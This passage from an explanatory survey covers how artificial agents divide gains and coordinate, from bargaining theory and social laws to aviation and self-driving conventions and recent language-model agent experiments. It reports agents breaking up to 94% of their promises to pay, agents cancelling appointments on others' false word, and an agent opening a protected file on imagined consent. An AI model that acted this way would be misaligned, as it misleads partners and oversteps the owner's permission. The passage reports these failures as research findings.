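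Suppose agent 2 can stay at home and get 1.2. B alone now gives it less than it would get at home, but a lottery that selects B at most 80% of the time gives it at least 1.2 on average. A designer who wants the largest total selects B 80% of the time, so agent 1 averages 5.4 and agent 2 averages 1.2. S is still the best option for the worse-off agent. The Nash solution now counts only what agent 2 gains above 1.2, so it moves from the even lottery to S.

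If agent 2 can still stay at home after the draw, it will do so whenever B is drawn, because B gives it 1 and staying at home gives it 1.2. Only S then remains. A designer who checks that the floor is met on average therefore also has to check that it is met at the last moment when an agent can walk away.

Agent 2 got a better deal under the Nash solution because it had a better alternative. That is reasonable between two concert-goers, but it also means that a party with more power to begin with has a higher floor, which is what it would get without a deal, and so ends up with more. If five farms would otherwise drain a village's spring, the village's floor is no water at all. Any amount of water, however small, would meet that floor, so only the principle used to choose the division can give the village more.

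Sun and Robaldo's *Norm Creation in Proposition Control Games* (2016) turns a version of the combined approach into an algorithm. Each agent in the model controls whether certain statements, such as "the bus stops", are true or false. Its goals are weighted logical formulas, and its payoff is the total weight of the goals that come true. A norm specifies what each agent should do when it sees a random signal, which works much like a traffic light.

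The designer looks for a correlated equilibrium. This is a set of probabilities for the possible combinations of actions, such that an agent that learns only its own part never gains by doing something else while the others do theirs. Rational agents comply because the designer considers no other signals. The condition also guarantees that each agent averages at least what it could secure by itself. Sun and Robaldo then choose among the correlated equilibria in four ways:

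- A utilitarian norm maximizes the sum of the expected payoffs.
- An egalitarian norm maximizes the lowest expected payoff.
- A Nash-product norm maximizes the product of the expected payoffs.
- An opportunity-balanced norm finds the equilibrium that each agent likes best and averages them.

In the concert game, the opportunity-balanced norm is again the even lottery.

The designer can compute all four in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. This is an advantage over restrictions of Shoham and Tennenholtz's kind, which are NP-complete to compute. Polynomial time is possible because the equilibrium conditions are linear inequalities, which standard software handles well. But the calculation needs a variable for every combination of actions, and twenty agents with two actions each have more than a million combinations, so the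 guarantee is most useful for small groups.

Sun and Robaldo's example of an ambulance and a bus at a crossroads is a good test of the principles. If the ambulance goes first, its payoff is 10 and the bus's is 0. If the bus goes first, the ambulance's payoff is −10 and the bus's is 5. The utilitarian norm always sends the ambulance first, as real traffic rules do. The opportunity-balanced norm sends the bus first half the time. The egalitarian norm makes the ambulance wait in 40% of meetings, so that both vehicles average 2. Before adopting a principle because it sounds fair, a designer should test it on cases where the stakes are this unequal.

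The algorithm can find only outcomes that self-interest already supports. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium, so all four norms prescribe it. The method helps agents divide a gain once something else has made cooperation stable.

### Agents trained apart

A single designer can apply one standard of fairness to every agent, but companies that train their agents separately may not agree on a standard, or even know that they differ. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied what happens when such agents meet. They call it normative disagreement when designers have trained agents on inconsistent standards for choosing among outcomes that benefit everyone.

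Some demands cannot be justified by any impartial standard of fairness. Suppose one outcome gives two agents 15 and 10, and a second gives them 1 and 11. The second agent prefers the second outcome, but swapping the agents' positions in it gives 11 and 1, which is worse for both than 15 and 10. An impartial standard must rank 1 and 11 no higher than 11 and 1, so it must reject both. This test rules out neither outcome in the concert game, because swapping positions in either one does not make it worse for both agents than the other.

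Stastny and colleagues used four games that agents play over many steps. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid, have an obvious way to cooperate. The other two require a choice between divisions. One is a repeated concert game with payoffs of either 4 and 1 or 2 and 2. In the other, the players can pick up some coins only together, and doing so gives the largest total but benefits one player more. Under a standard that favors equality, the disadvantaged player could also sometimes take coins alone.

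The researchers trained agents with two methods. In the first, an agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other agent learns. In the second, an elaborate form of tit for tat, an agent learns a cooperative way to play that maximizes a chosen standard, and a way to punish departures from it. The researchers then compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained apart.

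In the games with one obvious form of cooperation, agents trained separately usually still cooperated. In the bargaining games, their results fell slightly when they followed the same standard and sharply when they followed different ones. Agents trained by the first method had no explicit standard, but separate training runs settled on different divisions, so they clashed as well. In the coin game, agents of the tit-for-tat type sometimes mistook a different standard for cheating and imposed penalties meant to deter exploitation.

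The remedy was a flexible agent that accepts several standards of fairness. When it detects that the other agent is following a different standard that is also on its list, it picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of its standards. In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists shared no standard. In both bargaining games, one flexible agent was enough to improve results.

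Flexibility has a drawback, however. An agent that accepts both the largest total and a more equal division ends up with the equal division whenever its partner accepts nothing else. Each designer would therefore like the other side's agent to be the flexible one. If all designers make their own agents less flexible for this reason, the lists of acceptable divisions shrink and the clashes return.

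These were small learning systems in simple games, and each agent knew the other's payoffs. A language-model agent can state its standard in words, which makes disagreement easier to detect. But it may know less about the other side's stakes. And if it announces that it accepts several standards, its partner learns exactly how much it can demand.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

An agent can compromise on fairness without making unfair demands profitable. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposes that an agent should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also gets less than it would from the bargain the agent considers fair.

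Suppose two agents can get 12 each by full cooperation and 8 each without an agreement. One thinks 12 each is fair, while the other thinks it deserves 13 and its partner 11. If the first agent accepts 11 and lets the other have 13, it rewards the claim, and others will start to make similar ones. It can safely accept 10 for itself if the other gets 11. The other agent then gets less than the 12 it would have had from an equal split, so nobody has a reason to copy its claim, and both agents still do better than 8.

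When two agents divide a fixed sum, whatever one loses the other gains, so the responder has to penalize unfair offers by refusing some of them at random, which leaves both with nothing. A commenter on *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* describes random refusal as the typical way to enforce fairness between agents. Suppose the sum is 10 and the responder thinks 5 each is fair. If the proposer asks to keep 7, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/7. The proposer then averages just under 5, so it would have done better to offer an equal split.

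| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | Just under 83% | Just under 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | Just under 71% | Just under 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 9 | Just under 56% | Just under 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

The probability must be just under 5/7 because at exactly 5/7 the proposer would average 5 whether it asked for 5 or 7. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether an unfair demand needs to leave the proposer worse off. One proposed that each side get what the other thinks it deserves, which wastes less. Another replied that an agent with nothing to lose by an unfair demand might make one out of spite or by accident.

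Honest agents lose out too. If the proposer sincerely believes 6 is its fair share, one deal in six fails, even though both sides would have preferred a 6–4 split to nothing. In the concert game, suppose agent 2 thinks S is fair and agent 1 always chooses B. Agent 2 goes along just under half the time, so that agent 1 averages slightly less than the 3 it would get from S. Agent 2 averages 0.5, half of what it would get by always going along.

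Refusing is not a best reply once the offer has arrived, because the responder turns down 3 and gets 0. The policy benefits the responder only if proposers learn of it, through repeated dealings, reputation or readable code, and adjust their offers. Against a proposer that never adjusts, the responder loses money, so a designer should use the policy where the other side can probably predict it.

The rule also does not determine what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes that each agent already has an answer. *Cooperative Oracles* extends the idea to any number of players and gives each a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited, but that set must also be supplied from outside the rule. The rule adds a penalty for each concession to Stastny and colleagues' flexible agent, so that a partner gains nothing by insisting on its own standard.

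### When to bargain and when to apply a rule

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask how much effort agents should put into working out a division for each case. Contractualism justifies a norm by the agreement that the affected parties would reach under fair conditions. Levine and colleagues include the participation floor, rule out deception, manipulation and coercion, and suggest using the Nash product to measure how good an agreement is.

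Finding the ideal agreement may take more time or information than an agent has, so it can use a less demanding substitute. It can bring the people concerned together, simulate their negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply a precedent or rule from earlier bargaining. The agent should choose the method with the highest expected Nash product after subtracting for the time and information the method uses.

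Suppose the agents in the concert game have a rule to choose S, which gives a product of 6. Fresh bargaining would lead them to the even lottery, which gives 6.75, so bargaining is worthwhile only if the process itself reduces the product by less than 0.75. If all payoffs were ten times as large, the products would be 600 and 675, and bargaining would be worthwhile if it reduced the product by less than 75. Agents therefore do better to follow a rule in familiar cases with low stakes and to bargain in unusual ones with high stakes.

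A weakness of the formula is that the units used for payoffs can change the decision whether to look for the Nash solution, even though they don't change the solution itself. In this example, measuring agent 1's payoffs in units three times as large reduces the gain from bargaining from 0.75 to 0.25, while the cost stays the same. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as one possible formalization, and their practical advice doesn't rely on it.

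The researchers tested that advice on four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent has to decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when it can't reach the collaborator to ask. In half the cases, the best agreement was to follow the usual rule. In the other half, everyone concerned would benefit if the agent broke it. The researchers prompted the models to answer directly, to apply rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to decide first whether the case called for a rule or a negotiation.

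Applying rules took little computation and worked on the easy cases, but accuracy was low on the hard ones. Simulated negotiation was almost always right but used the most text. Models that first chose a method fell between the two in effort and stayed accurate on the easy cases. The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most.

The researchers wrote the cases and decided the correct answers by their own contractualist standard. The accuracy figures are therefore evidence that a prompt can get a model to apply the theory and judge when to spend effort on it, but not that the theory gives the right answers. An agent that breaks a rule because it imagines the owner would consent may also be wrong about the consent. If the agent can reach the owner, asking is usually a minor inconvenience compared with that mistake.

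### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

Agents can also bargain directly. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents cross a four-by-four board, paying a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. One agent started with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also had two green chips. An agent that reached the goal earned 20 points plus 5 for each chip it had left, and one that didn't scored 0. In the main version, agents could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing forced them to keep their promises.

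The researchers used 80 boards. On 20 of them, both agents could finish alone. On another 20, each needed the other. On the remaining 40, the red agent could finish alone but the blue agent needed help. Six models took part, each playing against a copy of itself. Before moving, the agents had up to eight turns to negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- A coded contract over squares listed which agent would pay for which of the other's moves, and the game made the payments automatically.
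- A natural-language contract covered the same payments, but a judge model read the negotiation at each turn to decide whether the agreement applied.
- A points contract transferred up to 20 points from an agent that reached the goal to its partner.

Without a contract, the agents broke 32% of their promises to pay, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Pairs earned an average of 77% of the highest possible joint score without a contract and 89% with the coded contract over squares. Where each agent needed the other, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with the coded contract and only 46% with the vaguer natural-language one. Agents with natural-language contracts made fewer additional deals, apparently because they thought the contract already covered what they needed.

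The boards with unequal positions are the most relevant to division. The red agent can score 70 alone, and the blue agent 0. If the blue agent needs the red agent to pay for one move and gives it 10 points in return, they can finish with 75 and 65, both more than they could score alone. Without a contract, no model achieved this on any of these boards. The coded contract over squares raised the blue agent's score by 68% on average but did not significantly change the red agent's.

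The form of the contract also affected the split. On the unequal boards, 49% of the contracts over squares had both agents pay for the same number of moves. Under the points contracts, only one agent received any points on 39% of these boards, or 74% for the two Qwen models. A red agent that made a take-it-or-leave-it offer finished an average of 7.4 points ahead. Choosing what agents bargain over may therefore affect the division as much as telling them to be fair.

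This evidence is limited. Most models played each board only once with each contract, and all six are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Because every agent faced a copy of itself, the experiment did not test for the clash between separately trained agents that Stastny and colleagues found. The automatic payments depended on an outside enforcer, which agents in an open market may not have.

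### Justifying an agreement by values

A contract covers only what the parties thought to include. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language-model agents commit to values instead of revealing their payoffs or code. A value indicates what an agent will try to achieve and how it will behave in situations nobody listed. Agents would also judge a proposed agreement by whether they can justify it to each party and to the institution that must enforce it.

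In the concert game, agent 1 could defend B by pointing to its larger total, and agent 2 could defend S by pointing to its own smaller share. Exchanging these reasons would not make either one correct, but it could show the agents that they disagree in good faith. They might then toss a coin instead of punishing each other. Edelman and colleagues report no test of such negotiations, and they list as an open problem how to stop agents from falsely claiming to act on principle. Agent 1, for example, has an obvious motive to claim that it believes in choosing the largest total. Agent 2 could ask whether agent 1 would still choose B if their positions were swapped, but a dishonest agent can say yes. A commitment would be more convincing if the agent had to make it before learning its position.

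## Writing a coordination convention that machines can follow

Once the parties have agreed on a division, someone has to turn it into instructions. "Loaded robots go first" may be enough for two warehouse workers, who can settle unusual cases when they meet. Robots from different developers may resolve those cases differently, or not at all, so a written convention has to cover them in advance.

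### The parts of a specification

A usable specification has eight parts. Here is an example of each for two robots that meet at the narrow corridor.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| When the convention applies | Two robots are within 5 metres of opposite ends of the corridor |
| Roles | One robot goes first and the other waits |
| How a robot knows its role | Each broadcasts whether it carries a load; a loaded robot goes before an empty one |
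| Action for each role | The first robot enters; the other stops behind a line until the first has left |
| Tie-breaker | If both are loaded or both are empty, the lower serial number goes first |
| Permitted exceptions | A robot with emergency medicine goes first, whatever the other carries |
| Response if the other does not comply | If the other has entered out of turn, stop, back out if necessary and report it |
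| Version in force | Each broadcasts the versions it holds; both use the newest one they share |

A robot needs the right information to find its role. If B's broadcast doesn't arrive, A cannot tell whether B is loaded. Waiting is a sensible default, but if both broadcasts fail, both robots wait forever. To prevent this, the specification could have each robot wait for a random time and then enter slowly, ready to back out.

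Exceptions can also create ties, for example when two robots carrying emergency medicine meet. Comparing serial numbers settles every tie because no two robots have the same one, but the same robots always win. That hardly matters if the wait is only a few seconds, though if waiting costs the owner money, taking turns or drawing lots is fairer.

Version numbers matter because two robots can each follow their own version of a rule perfectly and still fail to coordinate. Suppose version 1 gives priority to the robot with the lower serial number and version 2 to the one with the higher. If the lower-numbered robot runs version 1 and the other runs version 2, both enter. If the versions are swapped, both wait.

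### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had in mind a project to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could control them all, and without rules the robots would have to negotiate or call a central supervisor at almost every step. A social law is a compromise that forbids certain actions in certain situations and leaves each programmer free to choose among the rest.

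The designer first lists the states that agents may need to reach, such as every cell of a warehouse floor. A law is useful if an agent in any of these states has a legal plan that is guaranteed to take it to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. A stricter law lets an agent rely more on the others but leaves it fewer actions for its own plan.

*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) gives a small example of how a restriction can help everyone. Agents on a grid can move north, south, east or west. Without a law, an agent cannot rule out a collision, so the highest payoff it can guarantee itself is 0. If the law allows only clockwise movement, every agent reaches its destination and gets a payoff of 1.

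Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote traffic laws for robots on a square grid. The first law, for robots that cannot sense one another, requires them all to keep moving along one route that passes through every cell and returns to its start. The robots never collide, but on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot may need 9,999 moves to reach the cell just behind it.

The second law assumes that robots can see neighbouring cells. It lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the floor. Robots move right on odd rows and left on even ones, down on odd columns and up on even ones. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. This settles ties where two lanes cross, because only one robot can arrive along each lane at a time.

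More detailed rules govern movement inside the squares between the lanes. On a large grid with relatively few robots, a trip the length of the grid's side takes at most about three times as long as it would on an empty floor. Each programmer still decides where a robot goes and in what order. Shoham and Tennenholtz also considered giving each robot its own time slot for moving, but then every trip would take longer as more robots joined.

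They designed these laws by hand. Finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in general, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. When each state allows only a few moves, the problem becomes manageable under three further conditions:

- The number of states that agents must be able to reach is fixed.
- Each trip has a legal plan whose course is certain.
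- Those plans are short.

If any of the three conditions fails, the problem is NP-complete again. The problem is also manageable when an agent's state divides into components, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component. A designer has to find the law only once, before the robots start work, so a slow calculation may be acceptable.

A good law also forbids no more than necessary. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) gives the example of three factories that must each dump waste once every three days without killing the fish. Assigning each factory its own day bans it from dumping on the other two days, while a less restrictive law leaves each factory two possible days. Finding the smallest set of prohibitions that works is NP-hard, even when the agents each act only once, at the same time.

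Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that every agent obeys the law, and left open what happens if some don't. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* objects that agents follow such a law because their designers made them do so, and that an agent might do better by breaking it. For example, a robot whose destination is two cells behind it on an empty one-way lane could avoid a long detour by reversing. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) calls this question a paradox in the field: why would a self-interested agent obey a law that lowers its returns?

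The objection is correct, but it matters less inside one company's warehouse than on a public street. A law counts as useful if every agent can reach its goals under it, so the test rests on a wider principle than individual rationality. A designer who does not control all the robots also has to check whether any of them would gain by breaking the law.

### A fair coin for two agents

Two agents with opposed preferences need a tie-breaker that favours neither. Suppose they do well only if both choose B or both choose S. B gives agent 1 a payoff of 2 and agent 2 a payoff of 3, while S gives them 3 and 2. If they choose differently, neither gets more than 1. Istrate's *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* has them toss a coin together:

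1. Each agent picks 0 or 1 at random.
2. Each sends its number to the other.
3. If the numbers are equal, both choose B. If they differ, both choose S.

Each outcome has a probability of 1/2, so each agent averages 2.5. The draw is fair even if only one agent picks at random, as long as the other chooses its number without knowing the random one. If agent 1 always sends 0, agent 2's random number decides the outcome. The result is also self-enforcing, because the agent that loses the draw gets 2 by complying and at most 1 by refusing.

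The protocol fails if one agent can wait for the other's number. Agent 1 prefers S, which the agents play when the numbers differ. If it waits, it can answer 1 with 0 and 0 with 1, so it gets 3 every time and agent 2 gets 2. Agent 2 cannot detect this from a single draw, because either number could have been random. The twenty applicants in the Platonia Dilemma face the same risk, since the last to announce a number can choose the one that makes it the winner. Telling the agents to send at the same moment doesn't solve the problem, because messages on a network can arrive at different times.

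Both agents must therefore commit to a number before either reveals one. The computer scientist Manuel Blum published a method for this in 1981, for two people tossing a coin by telephone. A modern version works as follows:

1. Each agent picks its number and a long random string. It computes a hash of the two together with its own name, and sends only the hash. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
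2. After both hashes have arrived, each agent sends its number and string.
3. Each agent recomputes the other's hash. If it matches, they combine the numbers as before.

An agent can't change its number after the first step, because it would have to find another input with the same hash. Without the random string, the other agent could compute the hashes for 0 and 1 and see which one matched. Without the name, agent 2 could copy agent 1's hash and later copy agent 1's number and string. The numbers would then always be equal, which produces B, the outcome agent 2 prefers.

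Whichever agent reveals second still learns the result before the other does, and could withhold its number if it has lost. The specification therefore needs a deadline and a default that removes this advantage. For instance, if agent 1 fails to reveal its number in time, both choose B. Even then, the agents might disagree about whether a message met the deadline and choose differently. If both trust the marketplace where they meet, having the marketplace make the draw is simpler.

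### Aircraft that must choose opposite directions

TCAS II is a collision avoidance system for aircraft that warns pilots of nearby traffic and, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. The United States has required it since the end of 1993 on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats. According to slides by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a unit tracks up to 30 aircraft, works in one-second cycles and coordinates with another aircraft's unit through a radio data link. When aircraft A and B are on course to come too close, they choose directions like this:

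1. The first unit to identify the other aircraft as a threat, say A's, chooses up or down according to the two flight paths.
2. A's unit tells B's unit which direction it has chosen.
3. B's unit chooses the opposite direction.
4. If both units chose at the same moment and picked the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches. Each aircraft's transponder has a unique address.

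This convention has all the parts of a good specification. It includes exceptions, such as not telling an aircraft to descend when it is close to the ground. It also lets aircraft with different versions coordinate. The current version is 7.1, and EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014), a presentation for pilots, notes that TCAS versions are backwards compatible.

The response to non-compliance was harder to get right. Suppose A's unit advises a climb and B's advises a descent, but B's crew climbs instead. A should now reverse and descend. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) reports that a change to the reversal rule was proposed in 2004, after observers in Europe noticed weaknesses when one aircraft did not follow its advisory, as had happened in the Überlingen collision of 2002. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* tested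 the revised rule on more than eight million simulated encounters based on real flight tracks, including cases where one pilot ignores the advisory.

The wording of one advisory also caused problems. It told pilots to "adjust vertical speed", which always meant reducing it. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, reports that analysts found as many as 23 cases a year in which pilots did not respond correctly. Some did the opposite of what the advisory meant. Version 7.1 replaced the instruction with "level off". Where people carry out part of a convention, a designer has to test whether they understand its instructions, as well as whether the machines can follow them.

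Self-interest is enough to support the TCAS convention. If the other aircraft climbs, descending is safest for everyone on board, and neither crew cares much which direction it gets, so an arbitrary tie-breaker is acceptable. But a crew's best choice depends on what it expects the other crew to do, so the convention is only as reliable as that expectation. According to guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond to an advisory effectively takes on responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

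### Cars that keep their distance and give way

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for self-driving cars. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in 2017. One rule sets the minimum distance between a car and the car in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes more gently. The minimum distance is

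*d* = *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *w* the front car's speed, *t* the response time and *a* the rear car's highest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at *b* or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than *B*.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking rates are 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The rear car covers 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s before it responds, then needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the minimum distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

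If the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car must respond within *t* and then brake at *b* or harder until it has stopped or the distance is safe again. If every car in a lane follows this rule and the assumptions hold, no car hits the one in front. The guarantee doesn't cover a front car that stops dead because it has hit something. A rear car 56.5 metres behind would still be travelling at about 14 m/s when it reached the stopped car.

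The minimum distance depends heavily on the chosen values. It falls to about 40 metres with a response time of half a second, and to about 13 metres if the rear car can also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s². Shorter distances let more cars use the road but make the guarantee depend on more optimistic assumptions.

Self-interest only partly supports this rule. The rear car's owner wants some distance because a crash would hurt the passengers in that car. But it would also hurt the people in the front car, and an owner who ignores them may accept a shorter distance to save time or keep others from cutting in. Choosing values that protect both cars without wasting too much space is a decision about the welfare of everyone on the road.

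RSS handles non-compliance with another rule, that right of way is given, not taken. A car with priority at a junction must still brake for a car that enters out of turn, if it can do so safely. Self-interest also favours braking once the other car is in the way, since a crash is worse than losing priority. However, a driver who knows that RSS cars will brake can gain time by pushing in, so self-interest does not explain why that driver should wait. RSS addresses this by defining which car is to blame, but blame discourages pushing in only if it has consequences.

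A rule that prevents crashes can also leave cars waiting for each other. Engineers therefore distinguish safety (nothing bad happens) from liveness (every car eventually gets where it is going). *Rules of the Road* (2020) proposes a protocol for self-driving cars that guarantees both. It also points out that designers cannot fully guarantee one car's safety unless they specify how the other cars will behave. That is difficult to do when human drivers share the road.

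### Rules that a payoff table does not capture

An agent that breaks a convention usually suffers for it immediately, which isn't true of many other social rules. Frank Dignum, René Mellema and Maarten Jensen argue that game theory helps designers implement conventions but is "not very usable" for other social rules. In an example from Mellema and colleagues, a person stops in the middle of a street to greet a friend. This does her no harm, because other people walk around her, but they may tell her to move aside.

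A robot that follows this rule needs to recognise when it is in the way, know that people expect it to move, and understand their objections. To take part in a social practice, such as going shopping with friends, it would also have to know which places and objects are involved, what the others are likely to do, and what the activity means to them.

Dignum's claim is too strong if it means that game theory cannot explain norms, since repeated dealings and sanctions often give people a reason to follow norms. It is more convincing as advice about implementation. A payoff table can assign a lower payoff to blocking the street, but it does not define what counts as blocking it. Mellema and colleagues argue from concepts and examples, so they do not show how much better a robot would perform with a richer description.

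They also suggest how to avoid building a robot that keeps right when all the others keep left. The designer can give the robot a preference for avoiding collisions, with a slight bias towards the right when nothing else determines which side to take.

### From principles to rules that a computer can check

Principles such as respect for autonomy are even further from an instruction than "loaded robots go first". Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a process for turning them into rules, known as SLEEC after the five kinds of norm in the title. It has five stages:

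1. Engineers list what the agent can detect and do.
2. Lawyers, ethicists, users and others turn principles into rules.
3. Software checks the rules for conflicts and gaps.
4. Engineers build the rules into the agent's training and its controls.
5. Software checks a model of the agent against the rules.

Each rule states an event, a response and, where needed, a condition, a time limit and exceptions that begin with "unless". Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within 4 minutes of finding the person on the floor, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call during that time.

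These rules can conflict. Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The alarm requires the robot to call by minute 3, but the refusal forbids it to call until minute 4. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to 1 minute, so that it always ends before the smoke alarm's deadline.

A second check showed that the robot would never call on behalf of an unconscious person, because that person cannot agree. The revised rule lets a refusal block the call only if the person is responsive, so the robot also needs a way to detect responsiveness. If a project cannot provide a capability that the rules require, it may be cancelled, which Calinescu and colleagues regard as a good result.

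The shorter ban removes the conflict, but it protects a person who has refused help from an unwanted call for only 1 minute instead of 4, even when there is no fire. Giving the smoke alarm priority over a refusal would preserve the longer protection, and Calinescu and colleagues do this when they describe the robot's controls. When software finds a conflict, people still have to decide which principle should take priority.

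The final stage can catch errors in the design. In one example, engineers let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checking software finds a sequence in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot takes more than 4 minutes to call for help. The check covers only the model of the robot, so the real robot's sensors could still miss the fall.

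### Norms that change

A user may also change the rules while an agent is running. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of Karli, who tells her agent, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she says it may tell her husband about her prescriptions. The agent has to work out whether the second statement replaces the first, adds an exception to it or conflicts with it.

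For sensitive matters, Olson and colleagues treat an action as forbidden unless the person has permitted it. Their method then compares how broad the statements are and when the person made them:

| Statements | Result |
|---|---|
| A broad ban, then a narrower permission | The permission is an exception to the ban |
| A narrow permission, then a broader ban | The ban cancels the permission |
| A broad permission and a narrower ban, in either order | The ban is an exception to the permission |
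| A ban and a permission that partly overlap, in either order | The ban wins where they overlap |

The agent checks the result before carrying out a plan. For everyday actions such as walking, the method can instead treat anything not forbidden as allowed.

Olson and colleagues tested a chatbot on 1,536 artificial dialogues in which one user stated preferences and privacy rules and another asked about them, and it answered correctly every time. This is good evidence that the chatbot applies the method correctly, but the researchers also wrote the dialogues and the expected answers. The test doesn't show whether real users would want the method to resolve every conflict as it does. Someone who issues a broad ban may have forgotten an earlier permission that they still want to keep.

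The method also applies only one person's rules at a time, and it treats "you must share this" as permission to share, not an obligation. If several agents serve Karli, they need to receive her statements in the same order. An agent that receives the ban before the permission will share her prescriptions with her husband, while one that receives the permission first will not. Numbering her statements would solve this, for the same reason that the corridor robots need version numbers.

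### Shared rules for agents that talk

*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a simple task to test whether language-model agents need less of this detail because they can negotiate in ordinary language. Agents with access to their principals' calendars had to arrange half-hour meetings between a professor and one to seven students or teaching assistants. In some runs all the agents used GPT-5.4, and in others one agent, usually the professor's, used Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers told the agents how to use the calendars and messaging tools but gave them no rules for communicating.

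Honest agents often failed. Even with one student, the GPT-5.4 agents exchanged an average of 162 messages for a meeting that should have taken a few, mostly because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other after the booking. When several students wanted separate meetings, the professor's agent usually gave out slots in the order students asked and turned later students away, although moving an earlier booking could have made room for them.

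Group meetings were harder to schedule. When the professor's agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and kept each conversation separate, it failed in every run with more than one assistant. Letting it see all its conversations together raised its success rate with seven assistants from 0% to 90%. A group chat needed far fewer messages, but the agents talked over one another. In an example from Chugh and colleagues, Alice proposes Tuesday and Cara asks for Wednesday. The others then switch to Wednesday just as Cara accepts Tuesday.

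The researchers then replaced one assistant's agent with another that kept making excuses. The professor's agent often cancelled the meeting or never booked it, because nobody had specified how many people had to attend or who could postpone it. Agents also cancelled existing appointments when another agent falsely said they were off, because they had no rule about whose word was sufficient.

Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", a layer of software that manages an agent's dealings with other principals' agents. It would verify identities, deliver messages reliably and in order, screen messages for manipulation, apply shared norms, and keep records that institutions can use to investigate misconduct. The norms would determine who may speak next and about what. For important tasks, the agents would follow a formal contract that specifies, for example, when a meeting counts as settled,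 how many people must attend and who may postpone it. Software could check such a contract in advance for safety and liveness.

The experiments are good evidence that capable agents need shared rules, but Chugh and colleagues have not yet tested the harness. A simple instruction in each agent's prompt might prevent some of the failures, such as the endless thank-yous. That would be less reliable between companies, since each chooses its own model and prompt. Formal contracts also slow communication, because agents have to take turns to speak and screening delays every message.

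Chugh and colleagues leave open whether people should write the contracts, agents should write them, or software should derive them from a description of the task. Agents that write their own would first need a convention for proposing a contract, accepting it and knowing which draft is final.

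## Letting conventions form through repeated interaction

A convention can exist without anyone writing it down. The rowers in Hume's example fell into a common stroke without speaking, and artificial agents that interact often enough can also settle on one way of doing things. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) distinguish two strands of research on norms among artificial agents. One treats norms as explicit rules that sanctions or institutions enforce, while the other treats them as regularities that arise as agents adjust to the partners they happen to meet. Shoham and Tennenholtz, who had earlier written traffic laws for robots, studied unplanned conventions in *On the emergence of social conventions* (1997).

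Developers do not need to agree on a text for a convention of this kind to form, but this also means that nobody has checked whether the convention is good.

### The naming game

The standard experiment is the naming game, which goes back to work by the computer scientist Luc Steels in 1995. Agents have to agree on a name for something, and no name is better than any other. In the version for language models, each meeting follows the same steps:

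1. The experimenter draws two agents at random.
2. Each agent picks a name from a list without seeing the other's choice.
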